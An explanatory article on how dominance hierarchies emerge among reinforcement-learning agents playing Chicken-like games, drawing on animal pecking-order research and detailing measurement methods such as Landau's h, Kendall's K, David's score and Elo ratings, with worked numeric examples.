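# Dominance hierarchies among reinforcement-learning agents: how they emerge and how they are measured

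## What a dominance hierarchy is

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking that forms within a group when its members repeatedly compete for the same things and, in each pair, one comes to press its claim while the other gives way. Biologists have studied these rankings in animals for about a century. More recently, researchers have watched them form among reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. In these experiments, the ranking emerges from the agents' interactions and is not programmed. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) applies the vocabulary of animal research to learning agents with as few changes as possible.

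### From hens to a definition

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe was ten when he began recording which hens pecked which. Some hens pecked all the others, some were pecked by all the others, and the rest were somewhere in between. In 1922 he published the pattern as a *Hackliste*, or "pecking order" (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022, *The centennial of the pecking order*). If hen A pecked hen B, B did not peck back, though A was not necessarily bigger, older or stronger (Holme, 2022, *Universality out of order*). Two hens seemed to settle which would peck the other when they first met, and to keep to that order unless some rare incident reversed it.

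Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, repeated the observations on 13 young Leghorn hens over 60 days. The top hen pecked all twelve others, the second pecked eleven, and so on down in a straight line, except that three hens in the lower half formed a triangle in which the first pecked the second, the second pecked the third, and the third pecked the first. Among 11 cockerels they counted six such triangles. According to Wessel and Leigh (1941), in *Studies of the Flock Organization of the White-Throated Sparrow*, Schjelderup-Ebbe usually found no triangles in flocks of fewer than ten birds, but he rarely found a perfectly straight order in larger flocks.

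Biologists took some decades to agree on what dominance is. In the mid-twentieth century, primatologists often measured it by who got more food or more matings, then found that these were only loosely related to aggression. Strauss and colleagues treat a definition by Drews as the modern basis. Under this definition, one individual dominates another if it consistently wins their repeated contests and the other's default response is yielding "rather than escalation". A single win is therefore not enough. Two agents that take turns winning have no dominance relation, however peacefully they do it, and neither do two that fight to exhaustion at every meeting, even if the same one always wins. An agent that collects twice as much reward as its neighbour because it is better at finding food does not dominate the neighbour if the neighbour never yields.

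A dominance relation is a lasting pattern in which one member of a pair presses and the other yields. A dominance hierarchy is the set of all dominance relations in a group. Because dominance is a property of pairs, an agent's rank only summarises its place in that set of relations, and the same agent might rank differently in another group.

A hierarchy of four agents, A, B, C and D, is fully described by which agent dominates in each of the six pairs. If A dominates B, C and D, B dominates C and D, and C dominates D, the hierarchy is linear, because the agents can be listed from top to bottom with each dominating everyone below it. Chase and Lindquist (2016) use this pattern as their example of a linear hierarchy in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*. If C dominated A instead, the hierarchy would contain a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C and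 C dominates A. D would still be at the bottom, but A, B and C would each dominate exactly two others, and no ordering of the three would fit. Not every reversal creates a cycle. If the only change were that B dominated A, the two would swap places and the hierarchy would still be linear.

The six arrows among four agents can each point in two directions, which gives 2^6 = 64 possible hierarchies, of which 4! = 24 are linear. If a coin toss decided every pair, three groups in eight would be linear. For n agents the linear share is n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2), which shrinks fast as the group grows. Animal hierarchies vary in structure, but Strauss and colleagues report that they consistently contain fewer cycles than chance would produce. Either something links what happens in one pair to what happens in the next, or all the pairs settle on some common basis such as strength, and much of the debate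 about where rank comes from is over which of these explanations is right.

### Why a pair settles: the game of Chicken

Suppose two agents repeatedly meet over something that only one of them can have in full, such as a piece of food or the right of way through a narrow passage. If neither yields, they fight, and the fight may harm each of them more than winning would benefit it. They risk such a fight at every meeting until they settle into a dominance relation, in which the subordinate gives way and avoids injury, and the dominant gets what it wants without fighting. Leimar and McNamara (2023) write in *Game theory in biology* that animals may fight over positions while a hierarchy is forming, but can settle conflicts without further fighting once the relations exist. In the learning model of *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, a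 pair typically settled its dominance relation in its first contest, and most of the damage came in the early fights.

Game theorists describe the situation with the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove. Hawk is the action of pressing the claim and dove the action of yielding. Rachum and colleagues write the payoffs in general form, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell:

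| | Agent 2 plays dove | Agent 2 plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays dove | R, R | S, T |
| Agent 1 plays hawk | T, S | P, P |

The payoffs satisfy T > R > S > P. When a hawk, which presses, meets a dove, which yields, the hawk gets T and the dove gets S. Two doves get R each, and two hawks get P each.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither agent can do better by changing its own action while the other's stays the same. Dove against dove is unstable because either agent could switch to hawk and get T instead of R. Hawk against hawk is also unstable because either could switch to dove and get S instead of P. The outcomes in which one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove are both stable, since the hawk would fall from T to R by switching and the dove would fall from S to P. One of these equilibria favours agent 1 and the other favours agent 2, and the payoffs don't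 determine which one the agents reach. Two agents have a dominance relation when they habitually end up in the same one.

There is a further equilibrium, in which both agents randomise and each presses with probability

p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

At exactly that rate, the opponent does equally well with hawk and with dove. But if agent 1 plays hawk slightly more often than p, agent 2's best reply is dove, and the more agent 2 plays dove, the more agent 1 gains by playing hawk. Rachum and colleagues consider only two outcomes stable, those in which one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove.

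Dominance relations depend on S being larger than P, which means that giving way is better than fighting. Leimar and McNamara describe a case where this condition fails. When several honeybee queens emerge in one colony, at most one can inherit it, and a loser has no later chance to reproduce. A weaker queen gains nothing by withdrawing, so the queens fight to the death. Repeated conflict over something indivisible therefore produces dominance relations only if the one who yields still has something to lose.

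### Agents that learn

A reinforcement-learning agent begins with no knowledge of the game. It has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After it acts it receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm makes actions that paid well more probable and actions that paid badly less so. In one of the simplest versions, the agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth, and after each try it moves the estimate some way towards the reward r that it has just received:

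new Q = old Q + α (r − old Q).

The factor α is the learning rate. The higher it is, the fewer bad fights it takes to change the agent's behaviour, and at a high rate one can be enough. The agent also needs to explore, which means occasionally trying the action that currently looks worse. Otherwise it would never find out that it had been wrong or that things had changed.

Several agents learning at once are harder to predict than one, because each is part of the others' environment and changes it by learning. Whether agent 1 gets more reward from playing hawk depends on how often agent 2 yields, which depends on what agent 2 has learned from agent 1 so far. In Chicken, a few chance outcomes early in training may be enough to settle which agent yields. An agent whose opponent happened to yield learns to play hawk, and the opponent, which now faces hawk more often, learns to yield. This can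 happen even if the reward includes no term for rank.

In a larger group, an agent that cannot tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike. An agent with individual recognition, whose policy takes the opponent's identity into account, can learn to press against B and yield to C. Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies* describes a hen that could recognise 27 other birds, and *Low-rank Gallus gallus domesticus chicks are better at transitive inference reasoning* treats individual recognition as a requirement for chickens to form and keep a pecking order.

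### Wins and losses that carry over

A winner effect occurs when winning a contest makes an individual more likely to win its next one against a different opponent, and a loser effect occurs when losing makes it more likely to lose. Leimar and McNamara specify that the next opponent must be one the individual has not met before. This condition distinguishes a winner effect from an ordinary dominance relation, in which A beats B today because A beat B yesterday. In a learning agent, the counterpart is generalisation across opponents, where an update from one opponent changes the agent's behaviour towards others.

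In a bystander effect, C sees A beat B and afterwards gives way to A without a contest. This requires C to recognise A as an individual. Winner and loser effects do not require individual recognition, and they can produce a ranking among individuals who start out equal, because an early win makes the next win more likely and small differences grow. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* calls this the self-organisation hypothesis and contrasts it with the prior attribute hypothesis, in which rank follows from differences in strength that existed beforehand.

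The effects are hard to isolate in practice. One of Masure and Allee's cockerels ranked second of eleven until he lost a fight and injured an eye. He spent two weeks in another pen, and when he returned with the eye healed, he dropped to the bottom. Even a bird that Masure and Allee had never seen peck another cockerel now pecked him. They left open whether the defeat, the injury or the absence caused his fall.

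Controlled experiments separate the causes better, but their results do not transfer easily from pairs to groups. Chase and Lindquist report that in one species of cichlid fish, previous losers lost 87% of their later contests in isolated pairs. In groups of four they lost 59%, which is not significantly different from chance. A strong loser effect in pairs may therefore explain little about a group.

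### Strength or convention

*A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* defines fighting ability, which biologists also call resource holding potential, as the ability to win an escalated contest. If A is stronger than B, B is better off yielding, and the ranking reflects a difference between them that existed before they met.

But a ranking may also be a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, in which conventions are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most treatments agree that conventions are in some sense "up to us". Driving on the left is a typical example. A dominance relation between two equals looks similar, because either of the two stable outcomes would have worked and, once one is in place, neither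 party gains by departing from it alone. Unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, however, the parties are not indifferent between the outcomes. B would prefer the opposite arrangement, and keeps to this one only because A can be expected to press.

Leimar and McNamara now think that owners tend to win contests over territory mainly because they are stronger or value the place more, although this is easy to mistake for a pure convention that owners win. They recount an early experiment with male speckled wood butterflies, which hold sunlit spots on the forest floor. A researcher netted the owner of a spot and released him once another male had arrived. The new owner won every time, after a brief encounter, which suggested a convention. In later field observations, however, a male who had left his spot for a while typically took it back from the newcomer.

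A more direct test is to separate a group and then reunite it. If strength determines rank, the same individuals should dominate again. Chase and Lindquist describe an experiment in which researchers separated cichlid fish for two weeks, long enough for them to forget one another. Among isolated pairs, the same fish dominated both times in 94% of cases. In groups of four, this held for only 75% of the pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time. Strength or some other lasting attribute clearly had some effect, since a random reshuffle would reproduce a given order of four only once in 24 tries, but it did not fully determine the hierarchy. Learning agents allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can give them all the same algorithm and payoffs, so that a ranking cannot reflect differences in fighting ability.

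### Terms that sound similar

In game theory, a dominant strategy is an action that is best for a player whatever the other player does. The term is unrelated to one agent dominating another. In Chicken, neither agent has a dominant strategy, because it is better to play hawk against dove and dove against hawk. If hawk were a dominant strategy, both agents would do best to play it every time, and no pair would settle into a dominance relation.

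Hierarchical reinforcement learning usually refers to a method for training a single agent on a long task. The programmer splits the agent's policy into layers. An upper layer sets subgoals, such as reaching a door, and a lower layer works out the movements. The layers do not compete for anything, so neither yields to the other.

A chain of command, like a dominance hierarchy, ranks several agents. Companies and armies show these ranks with titles and insignia, and Rachum and colleagues regard the chain of command as an extension of human dominance behaviour to groups too large for any one person to grasp. Developers build something similar when they organise language-model agents into managers and workers. A designer who assigns a ranking writes it into the system beforehand, for example in the role descriptions or in the set of actions open to each agent, whereas an emergent ranking has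 to be worked out afterwards from the record of which agents pressed and which yielded. Both kinds of ranking can exist in the same group, and they can differ. For example, the agent that a designer named manager may be the one that gives way in actual contests.

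## How a hierarchy is detected and measured

An experiment with learning agents produces a log of which two agents met, when, and whether each pressed or yielded. To find a dominance hierarchy in the log, a researcher has to check whether pairs have settled relations, whether those relations form a line, how reliably the higher agents win, and whether the order lasts. A population may score high on one of these and low on another. Strauss and colleagues give the example of one dominant animal that wins 51% of its contests with a subordinate and another that wins 100%. These two relations look the same if researchers draw each one as an arrow.

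### Which pairs have settled

A meeting in the game of Chicken has a winner only if one agent presses and the other yields. Researchers usually begin by recording the wins in a win matrix, where the entry in row i and column j, s_ij, is the number of times agent i beat agent j. Dividing s_ij by the number of meetings between i and j that had a winner gives P_ij, i's win proportion against j.

Win proportions leave out the meetings that nobody won. Suppose that A and B meet 100 times and fight in 90 of the meetings, and that A wins the other ten. A's win proportion is 1.0, although B hardly ever yields. Rachum and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how often each agent presses. They count a pair as settled if one agent's rate of pressing exceeds the other's by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.55. A fight adds equally to both rates and mutual yielding adds to neither, so the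 difference comes to

(s_ij − s_ji) / n_ij,

where n_ij is the number of all the pair's meetings. For the pair that fights 90 times, the difference is only 0.10. If A instead won 80 meetings and B five, with no winner in the other 15, it would be 0.75 and A would be dominant. Perfect turn-taking gives zero. The choice of 0.55 is somewhat arbitrary, and a lower threshold would count more pairs as settled.

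Two agents that have met often without either prevailing have a tied relation, and researchers usually add half a subordinate to each agent's count. An empty cell, where two agents have no recorded contests, is harder to interpret. De Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke (2006), in *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies*, point out that a subordinate animal may be keeping its distance because the pair settled their relation before observation began. Two animals that spend time close together without any contest probably have no dominance relation. If members of a population can avoid one another, the log may therefore contain no contests for some of the most one-sided relations.

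Random pairing removes this difficulty. Rachum and colleagues randomly pair six agents in each of 512 episodes between policy updates, so each pair meets about 100 times with both policies fixed.

### Counting cycles

In an invented population of six agents, A dominates all the others. B dominates C, C dominates D and D dominates B, and each of these three dominates E and F. E dominates F. Every pair has had ten decisive contests, and the dominant agent has won nine. The table shows how many times the agent in each row beat the agent in each column.

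| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | – | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 1 | – | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 9 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |

Let V_i be the number of subordinates of agent i and N the number of agents. In a linear hierarchy the V's are N − 1, N − 2 and so on down to 0, which is as far apart as they can be. If all agents dominate equally many others, each V is (N − 1)/2. Landau's h, which dates from 1951, measures where a group lies between these extremes:

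h = 12 / (N³ − N) × Σ (V_i − (N − 1)/2)².

The factor in front scales h so that it equals 1 for a linear hierarchy, and h is 0 when all the V's are the same. For the six agents, the squared deviations from 2.5 add up to 6.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 = 15.5, so h = 12 × 15.5 / 210, or about 0.89.

Kendall's K is based on a count of cyclic triads, which are sets of three agents whose relations form a cycle. Counting triads is sufficient because, in a hierarchy where every pair has settled, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. There is no need to search for them, since the number d follows from the V's:

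d = N(N − 1)(2N − 1)/12 − ½ Σ V_i².

Here d = 27.5 − 26.5 = 1, which is the triad of B, C and D. K compares d with the largest number of cyclic triads that a group of that size can contain, which is (N³ − 4N)/24 for even N and (N³ − N)/24 for odd N:

K = 1 − d / d_max.

Six agents can form at most eight cyclic triads, so K = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

Shizuka and McDonald (2012), in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, proposed a third index, triangle transitivity. It starts from P_t, the proportion of triads that are transitive, meaning that they contain no cycle, and counts only triads in which all three pairs have interacted. Three arrows can point in eight combinations and two of them form a cycle, so chance alone makes three-quarters of triads transitive. The index sets that level to zero:

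t_tri = 4 (P_t − 0.75).

Six agents form 20 triads, 19 of which are transitive in the example, and t_tri is 0.80.

When every pair of agents has a settled dominance relation, h, K and t_tri depend only on d, the number of cyclic triads. For six agents, h = 1 − d/8.75, K = 1 − d/8 and t_tri = 1 − d/5. A single cyclic triad therefore gives h = 0.89, K = 0.875 and t_tri = 0.80. Because the scales differ, an h from one experiment cannot be compared directly with a t_tri from another.

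The indices do differ when some pairs have never met. An older procedure gave each agent half a subordinate for every unknown pair, as if the pair had tied. de Vries (1995), in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies*, showed that this makes h systematically too low. His corrected index, h′, is the average of h over random ways of filling in the unknown arrows. With u unknown pairs, this average works out at

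h′ = h + 6u / (N³ − N),

where h is the value that the older procedure gives. Suppose that C and D had never met. Counting half a subordinate for each gives h = 0.914, and the correction raises it to 0.943. That is halfway between 0.886, which is correct if C dominates D and the cycle exists, and 1, which is correct if D dominates C. The correction removes the downward bias, but researchers still don't know which of the two hierarchies they have.

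### How much order chance produces

An h of 0.89 is best judged against the average h for random arrows, which is above the minimum of 0. Random arrows make a quarter of the triads cyclic on average. In a group of six, that is five of the 20 triads, which gives an h of 1 − 5/8.75 = 0.43. For a group of N, the average h is 3/(N + 1), which is 0.75 for a group of three and 0.14 for a group of twenty. The same h is therefore much stronger evidence of order in a large group than in a small one.

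Of the 32,768 possible hierarchies of six agents, only 720 (2.2%) are linear, and another 960 have exactly one cyclic triad. If coin tosses decided which agent in each pair dominated, the result would be at least as orderly as the invented hierarchy in 1,680 cases out of 32,768, or 5.1%, which just misses the usual 5% cut-off for ruling out chance. With five agents, even a perfectly linear hierarchy would miss the cut-off, because 11.7% of the possible hierarchies are linear. A single run with few agents can therefore hardly demonstrate that they tend towards a linear order, so the evidence has to come from many runs. Rachum and colleagues found cycles in only 17 of the 248 distinct hierarchies that their populations formed, whereas coin tosses would have produced cycles in about 98% of them.

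Coin tosses are the simplest null model, a description of how the data would look without the effect under study. More order than coin tosses would produce does not show where the order came from, because a group of unequal fighters that never learned anything would have it too. *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests* (2025) counts cycles of three in networks of fencing matches and compares them with two kinds of randomised network, a stricter kind that keeps each fencer's number of wins and losses and one that does not. The stricter kind would be useless for the six agents above, because when every pair has settled, the number of subordinates each agent has already fixes the number of cycles of three.

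Other null models keep the ranking and randomise the behaviour that produced it. In *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, Hobson and DeDeo (2015) observed two newly formed groups of monk parakeets for 24 days. They then generated random records of aggression that preserved each bird's dominance score but imposed no rule about who attacked whom. After about a week, the real birds attacked those close to them in rank more often than in the random records. The birds' choice of targets therefore depended on relative rank, which the ranking alone would not have shown.

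*Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo, 2018) analysed 172 animal groups. In 77% of them, the pattern of aggression was consistent with animals attacking anyone ranked below them, without favouring particular ranks. Simulated animals that knew only their own wins and losses mostly produced the same pattern. A learning agent may likewise hold a stable rank without representing the ranking in its policy.

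### How steep the order is

Landau's h does not depend on how often the dominant agents win, as long as the arrows stay the same. If the dominant agent in every pair of the example won six contests in ten instead of nine, and a researcher drew an arrow for any majority, h would still be 0.89. But no pair would count as settled under the 0.55 threshold.

De Vries and colleagues measure steepness with David's score, which rates an agent by its win proportions and gives more weight to wins over successful opponents. Let w_i be the sum of agent i's win proportions and l_i the sum of its loss proportions. The score also includes w2_i, in which each win proportion is multiplied by the opponent's w, and l2_i, in which each loss proportion is multiplied by the opponent's l:

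DS = w + w2 − l − l2.

In the example, A has w = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and l = 0.5. The other agents' w values add up to 10.5 and their l values to 14.5, so A's w2 = 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45 and its l2 = 0.1 × 14.5 = 1.45. A's score is 4.5 + 9.45 − 0.5 − 1.45 = 12. To compare groups of different sizes, de Vries and colleagues add N(N − 1)/2 to the score and divide by N, which here gives (12 + 15)/6 = 4.5.

A's normalised score and its w, the plain sum of its win proportions, are both 4.5. The two are always equal when every pair has met, because the weighting by opponents cancels out. The more elaborate formula makes a difference only when some pairs are missing. Consistent with this, *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) ranks its simulated agents by average win proportion and reports that this index performs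 almost as well as David's score.

Steepness is the absolute slope of the straight line that best fits the normalised scores plotted against rank. The six agents score 4.5, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9, 1.3 and 0.5, which gives a steepness of 0.71. If F won four more of its ten contests with A, A's score would fall to 4.1, F's would rise to 0.9, and steepness would drop to 0.59. If the dominant agent in each pair won only six contests in ten, steepness would be 0.18. In a linear hierarchy where the higher agent wins any contest with probability p, steepness is 2p − 1 for any group size.

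A win proportion of 1.0 may come from one contest or from a hundred. De Vries and colleagues therefore replace P_ij with

D_ij = (s_ij + 0.5) / (n_ij + 1),

where n_ij is now the number of contests with a winner. One win out of one gives 0.75 and five out of five give 0.92. In an invented group of five animals, multiplying all the wins and losses by five left the steepness from raw proportions at 0.92, while the corrected steepness rose from 0.52 to 0.79. For the six agents above, the correction lowers steepness from 0.71 to 0.64.

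Steepness also needs a null model. De Vries and colleagues keep the number of contests in each pair and choose the number of wins at random, with every split equally likely. They repeat this at least 2,000 times and count how often the random steepness is at least as high as the observed value. In another of their invented groups, with seven members, h′ was 0.946, far above the 0.375 expected by chance, but steepness was 0.362, not significantly above the 0.283 expected by chance. The hierarchy was almost perfectly linear, but the wins were too evenly divided to show that higher-ranked members won reliably.

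### Whether the order lasts

A win matrix contains no dates. If A wins all ten contests in the first half of a run and B wins all ten in the second, the matrix shows ten wins each, as it would for two agents that had never settled. Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, avoids this by processing the contests one by one. Before each contest, the ratings R_i and R_j give agent i an expected result of

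E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

After the contest, i's rating changes according to how far the actual result S, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, differs from E:

new R_i = R_i + k (S − E).

The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The step size k determines how much a single contest counts. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) rates artificial agents this way, starting them at 1200 with k = 32. If A is rated 1300 and B 1200, A's expected result is 0.64, so A would gain 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points by winning and drop 20.5 by losing. With a larger k, ratings adjust faster after a change but fluctuate more. According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026), settling time is inversely proportional to k, while the variance of the error is proportional to k.

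Because Elo gives recent contests more influence, the same results in a different order produce different ratings. If agents A and B both start at 1200, and A wins the first five contests and B the next five, B finishes about 50 points ahead. If B's wins came first, A would finish about 50 points ahead. This gap is useful if the agents really did swap places, but meaningless if nothing changed and the wins only happened to fall in that order. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares AI models on questions about scientific literature, warns of this sensitivity in its own online ratings.

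Sánchez-Tójar, Schroeder and Farine (2018), in *A practical guide for inferring reliable dominance hierarchies and estimating their uncertainty*, propose randomised Elo to remove the accidental effect of contest order. They shuffle the contests many times, compute the ratings for each shuffled order and average them. The spread between shuffles shows how uncertain each agent's place is. Shuffling also erases any real change in rank over time, so Farine and Sanchez-Tojar (2021), in *Inferring Dominance Hierarchies and Estimating Uncertainty*, describe their software's custom Elo functions as meant for animals with fairly stable ranks. A researcher who wants to use randomised Elo on learning agents should first check that the hierarchy was stable during the contests.

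One way to measure a hierarchy's stability is to compare it at two points in a run and calculate the share of pairs in which dominance has reversed. Rachum and colleagues define a distance of this kind, which is 0 when no pair has reversed and 1 when all have. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk count changes of rank and pair-flips, which occur when an attack within a pair goes in the opposite direction from the previous one. In the hen groups they used for comparison, pair-flips clustered early in the observations and rarely coincided with a change of rank.

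The winner can change from one contest to the next even when the agents' relationship doesn't. If the dominant agent wins nine contests in ten, independently, the winner still differs between 18% of successive contests. Ranks can also shift by chance. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk note that the measured order in their model can change over time even when they hold every agent's fighting power constant. For learning agents, the length of the run matters too. In preliminary trials with higher learning rates, Rachum and colleagues saw agents keep a rank for some generations and then move to another, so stopping the log early would have made the hierarchy look stable.

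### Ratings when there are cycles

A rating places every agent on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle. Suppose B beats C, C beats D and D beats B in nine contests out of ten, and each pair meets equally often. Their Elo ratings settle around the same value, so Elo would predict an even contest in every pair, as it would for three agents that each won half their contests against the others. Randomised Elo does not help, because the cycle doesn't depend on the order of the contests.

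If the three do not meet equally often, the ratings go wrong in another way. A win probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 382 Elo points. Suppose B meets C and C meets D, but B and D never meet. B's rating then settles about 382 points above C's, and C's about 382 above D's. The gap of 763 points between B and D implies that B would win 99% of their contests, but D would actually win 90%. If B and C were the pair that never met, C would have the highest rating and B the lowest.

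In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that when differences in strength between pairs are not additive, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings. They also proved that any fixed pairing scheme that connects all players, at least indirectly, has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. Ratings can therefore hover around fixed values even when the agents do not form a linear hierarchy. The pairing problem is worse if a system matches agents by current rating or lets them choose opponents, because the ratings then depend on a pairing scheme that keeps changing.

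Alternatively, a researcher can split the results into a transitive part, which a single scale can represent, and a cyclic part, which it cannot. The researcher converts each pair's win probability into a gap in Elo points and averages each agent's gaps, counting zero for the agent against itself. These averages are the agents' ratings. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the cycle of B, C and D, each agent has one gap of +382 and one of −382, so all the ratings are zero and the results are entirely cyclic. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) credits David Balduzzi and colleagues with a related extension of Elo, called m-Elo, which adds further numbers per player so that the rating can express cycles.

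A cyclic part can appear even when the hierarchy contains no cycle. If three agents form a linear hierarchy and the higher-ranked agent in each pair wins nine contests in ten, averaging the gaps gives ratings of 254, 0 and −254. These ratings predict a gap of 509 points between top and bottom, but the actual gap is 382, as in the other pairs. The method counts the mismatch as a cyclic part of 127 points per pair. This happens because Elo assumes that gaps add up, which is a much stronger condition than linearity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) distinguishes these two conditions. A coherent ranking exists if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a different decomposition, which can represent this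 kind of order even if the gaps do not add up, but its scores are harder to read as a ranking.

Counting cyclic triads is a more direct test for a small population in which every pair has met, while the decomposition is more useful when there are many agents and their win probabilities vary widely. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues studied strategies in real games and compared their overall structure to a spinning top, with few cycles among the strongest and weakest strategies and many in between. Rachum and colleagues applied this idea to their own populations by examining which ranks were most often part of a cycle.

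### Where measurements mislead

Researchers sometimes have a log of rewards but no log of contests, and they can't reliably infer the ranking from rewards alone. With the payoffs that Rachum and colleagues use, an agent gains 5 points for a win and loses 2 for yielding. If the six agents in the example always behaved according to their arrows, B, C and D would each earn 11 points from one contest with each opponent, even though each of them dominates one of the other two. Unequal rewards don't establish dominance either, since one agent may just be better at collecting them.

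With too few contests, chance alone can make one agent appear to dominate another. If two agents press or yield at random, half the time each, and meet five times, there is an 11% chance that their rates of pressing differ by more than 0.55. In a group of six such agents, one or two of the 15 pairs would then appear to have a settled dominance relation. With ten meetings per pair, the chance falls to 1.2%. No single number of contests is enough for every population. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues simulated contests between individuals of known rank to see how much data was needed to recover the order, and the amount depended on how steep the hierarchy was, according to Imperial College London's *Who's the boss*.

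Averaging over runs is particularly risky with identical agents, because each run may settle on a different order. Over hundreds of runs, agent 1 would dominate agent 2 in about half, so the average would show no hierarchy even if every run had produced a perfectly linear one. Averaging a few runs can also produce a cycle that occurred in none of them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters that carries over to three runs. If the runs rank their agents a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a is above b in two of the three runs, b is above c in two, and c is above a in two.

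Rachum and colleagues avoid this by averaging over ranks, so that the top agent of one run is grouped with the top agents of the others, whatever their index numbers. But sorting any set of unequal numbers produces a descending line, even if the differences are pure noise. This hardly affects their result because each agent plays 512 times between updates. After sorting, six agents that pressed at random would differ by only about 0.06 from top to bottom, while the real agents spread over most of the range from 0 to 1. With 20 contests per agent, random play would produce a difference of nearly 0.3.

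## Two identical learners in the game of Chicken

A dominance hierarchy is made up of relationships between pairs, so the simplest case has only two agents. Even if both run the same learning algorithm, face the same payoffs and are equally strong, they tend to become unequal, with one always pressing and the other always yielding. The payoffs in this section, T = 5, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −10, come from Chicken Coop, Rachum and colleagues' version of the game for larger groups.

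### How a small difference grows

Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays hawk and q the probability that agent 2 does. Agent 1's expected payoff is 5(1 − q) − 10q from hawk and −2q from dove, so hawk is better by 5 − 13q. Hawk is therefore the better choice when q is less than 5/13, or about 38%. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, both agents randomise with p = q = 5/13.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed a very simple kind of learner for games with two players and two actions. Each player keeps adjusting its probability in the direction that raises its expected payoff, and moves faster where the payoff rises more steeply. Agent 1's expected payoff is 5p − 2q − 13pq, and agent 2's is the same with p and q exchanged, which gives the two learning equations

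dp/dt = 5 − 13q

dq/dt = 5 − 13p.

Both rates of change are zero at p = q = 5/13. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to a gap between the agents, and adding them shows what happens to their total:

d(p − q)/dt = 13(p − q)

d(p + q)/dt = −13(p + q − 10/13).

The total moves towards 10/13, its value at the symmetric equilibrium, but the gap grows exponentially. This makes the equilibrium a saddle, a point that attracts in one direction and repels in another.

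Suppose agent 1 starts with a 0.39 probability of pressing and agent 2 with 0.38, and each update changes a probability by 0.01 times the rate in the equations. The gap grows by 13% per update. After 36 updates agent 2 has stopped pressing, and after 41 agent 1 presses every time. Starting with a gap one-tenth as large would add only about 19 updates.

The equations also show that two agents with no gap between them would never split; both would move to 5/13 and stay there. Learners that choose their actions at random soon have different experiences, so they rarely remain exactly equal, but deterministic learners can. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) tested an agent called AIξ, which keeps a statistical model of its opponent and plans several moves ahead. Two exact copies of it chose the same action in every round of Chicken and failed to learn properly.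 When one copy planned nine moves ahead and the other eight, the one that planned further became what Poland and Hutter call the "dominant defector", the player that presses while the other gives way.

### Who gains from dominance

| Behaviour | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always presses, agent 2 always yields | 5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| They take turns pressing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
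| Both always yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both press with probability 5/13 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Both always press | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The two agents together do better under dominance than at the symmetric equilibrium, mainly because they stop fighting. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent presses with probability 5/13, so they fight in about 15% of their meetings and lose more in those fights than they gain in all their other meetings. But only the dominant agent benefits from dominance, while the subordinate's payoff falls from −0.77 to −2.

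The subordinate still can't gain by challenging in the short term. If both agents press, it gets −10 instead of the −2 it would get by yielding. Pressing would raise its expected payoff only if the dominant agent yielded in more than 8/13 of their meetings, so an occasional lapse by the dominant agent is not enough to overturn the relation. Over a longer period, challenging might be worthwhile. The subordinate loses 8 points with each challenge, but if the two eventually swapped roles, it would gain 7 points in every later meeting and recover the loss from ten challenges in 12 meetings. A learner that follows only its immediate payoff can't accept those losses for the sake of the later gain.

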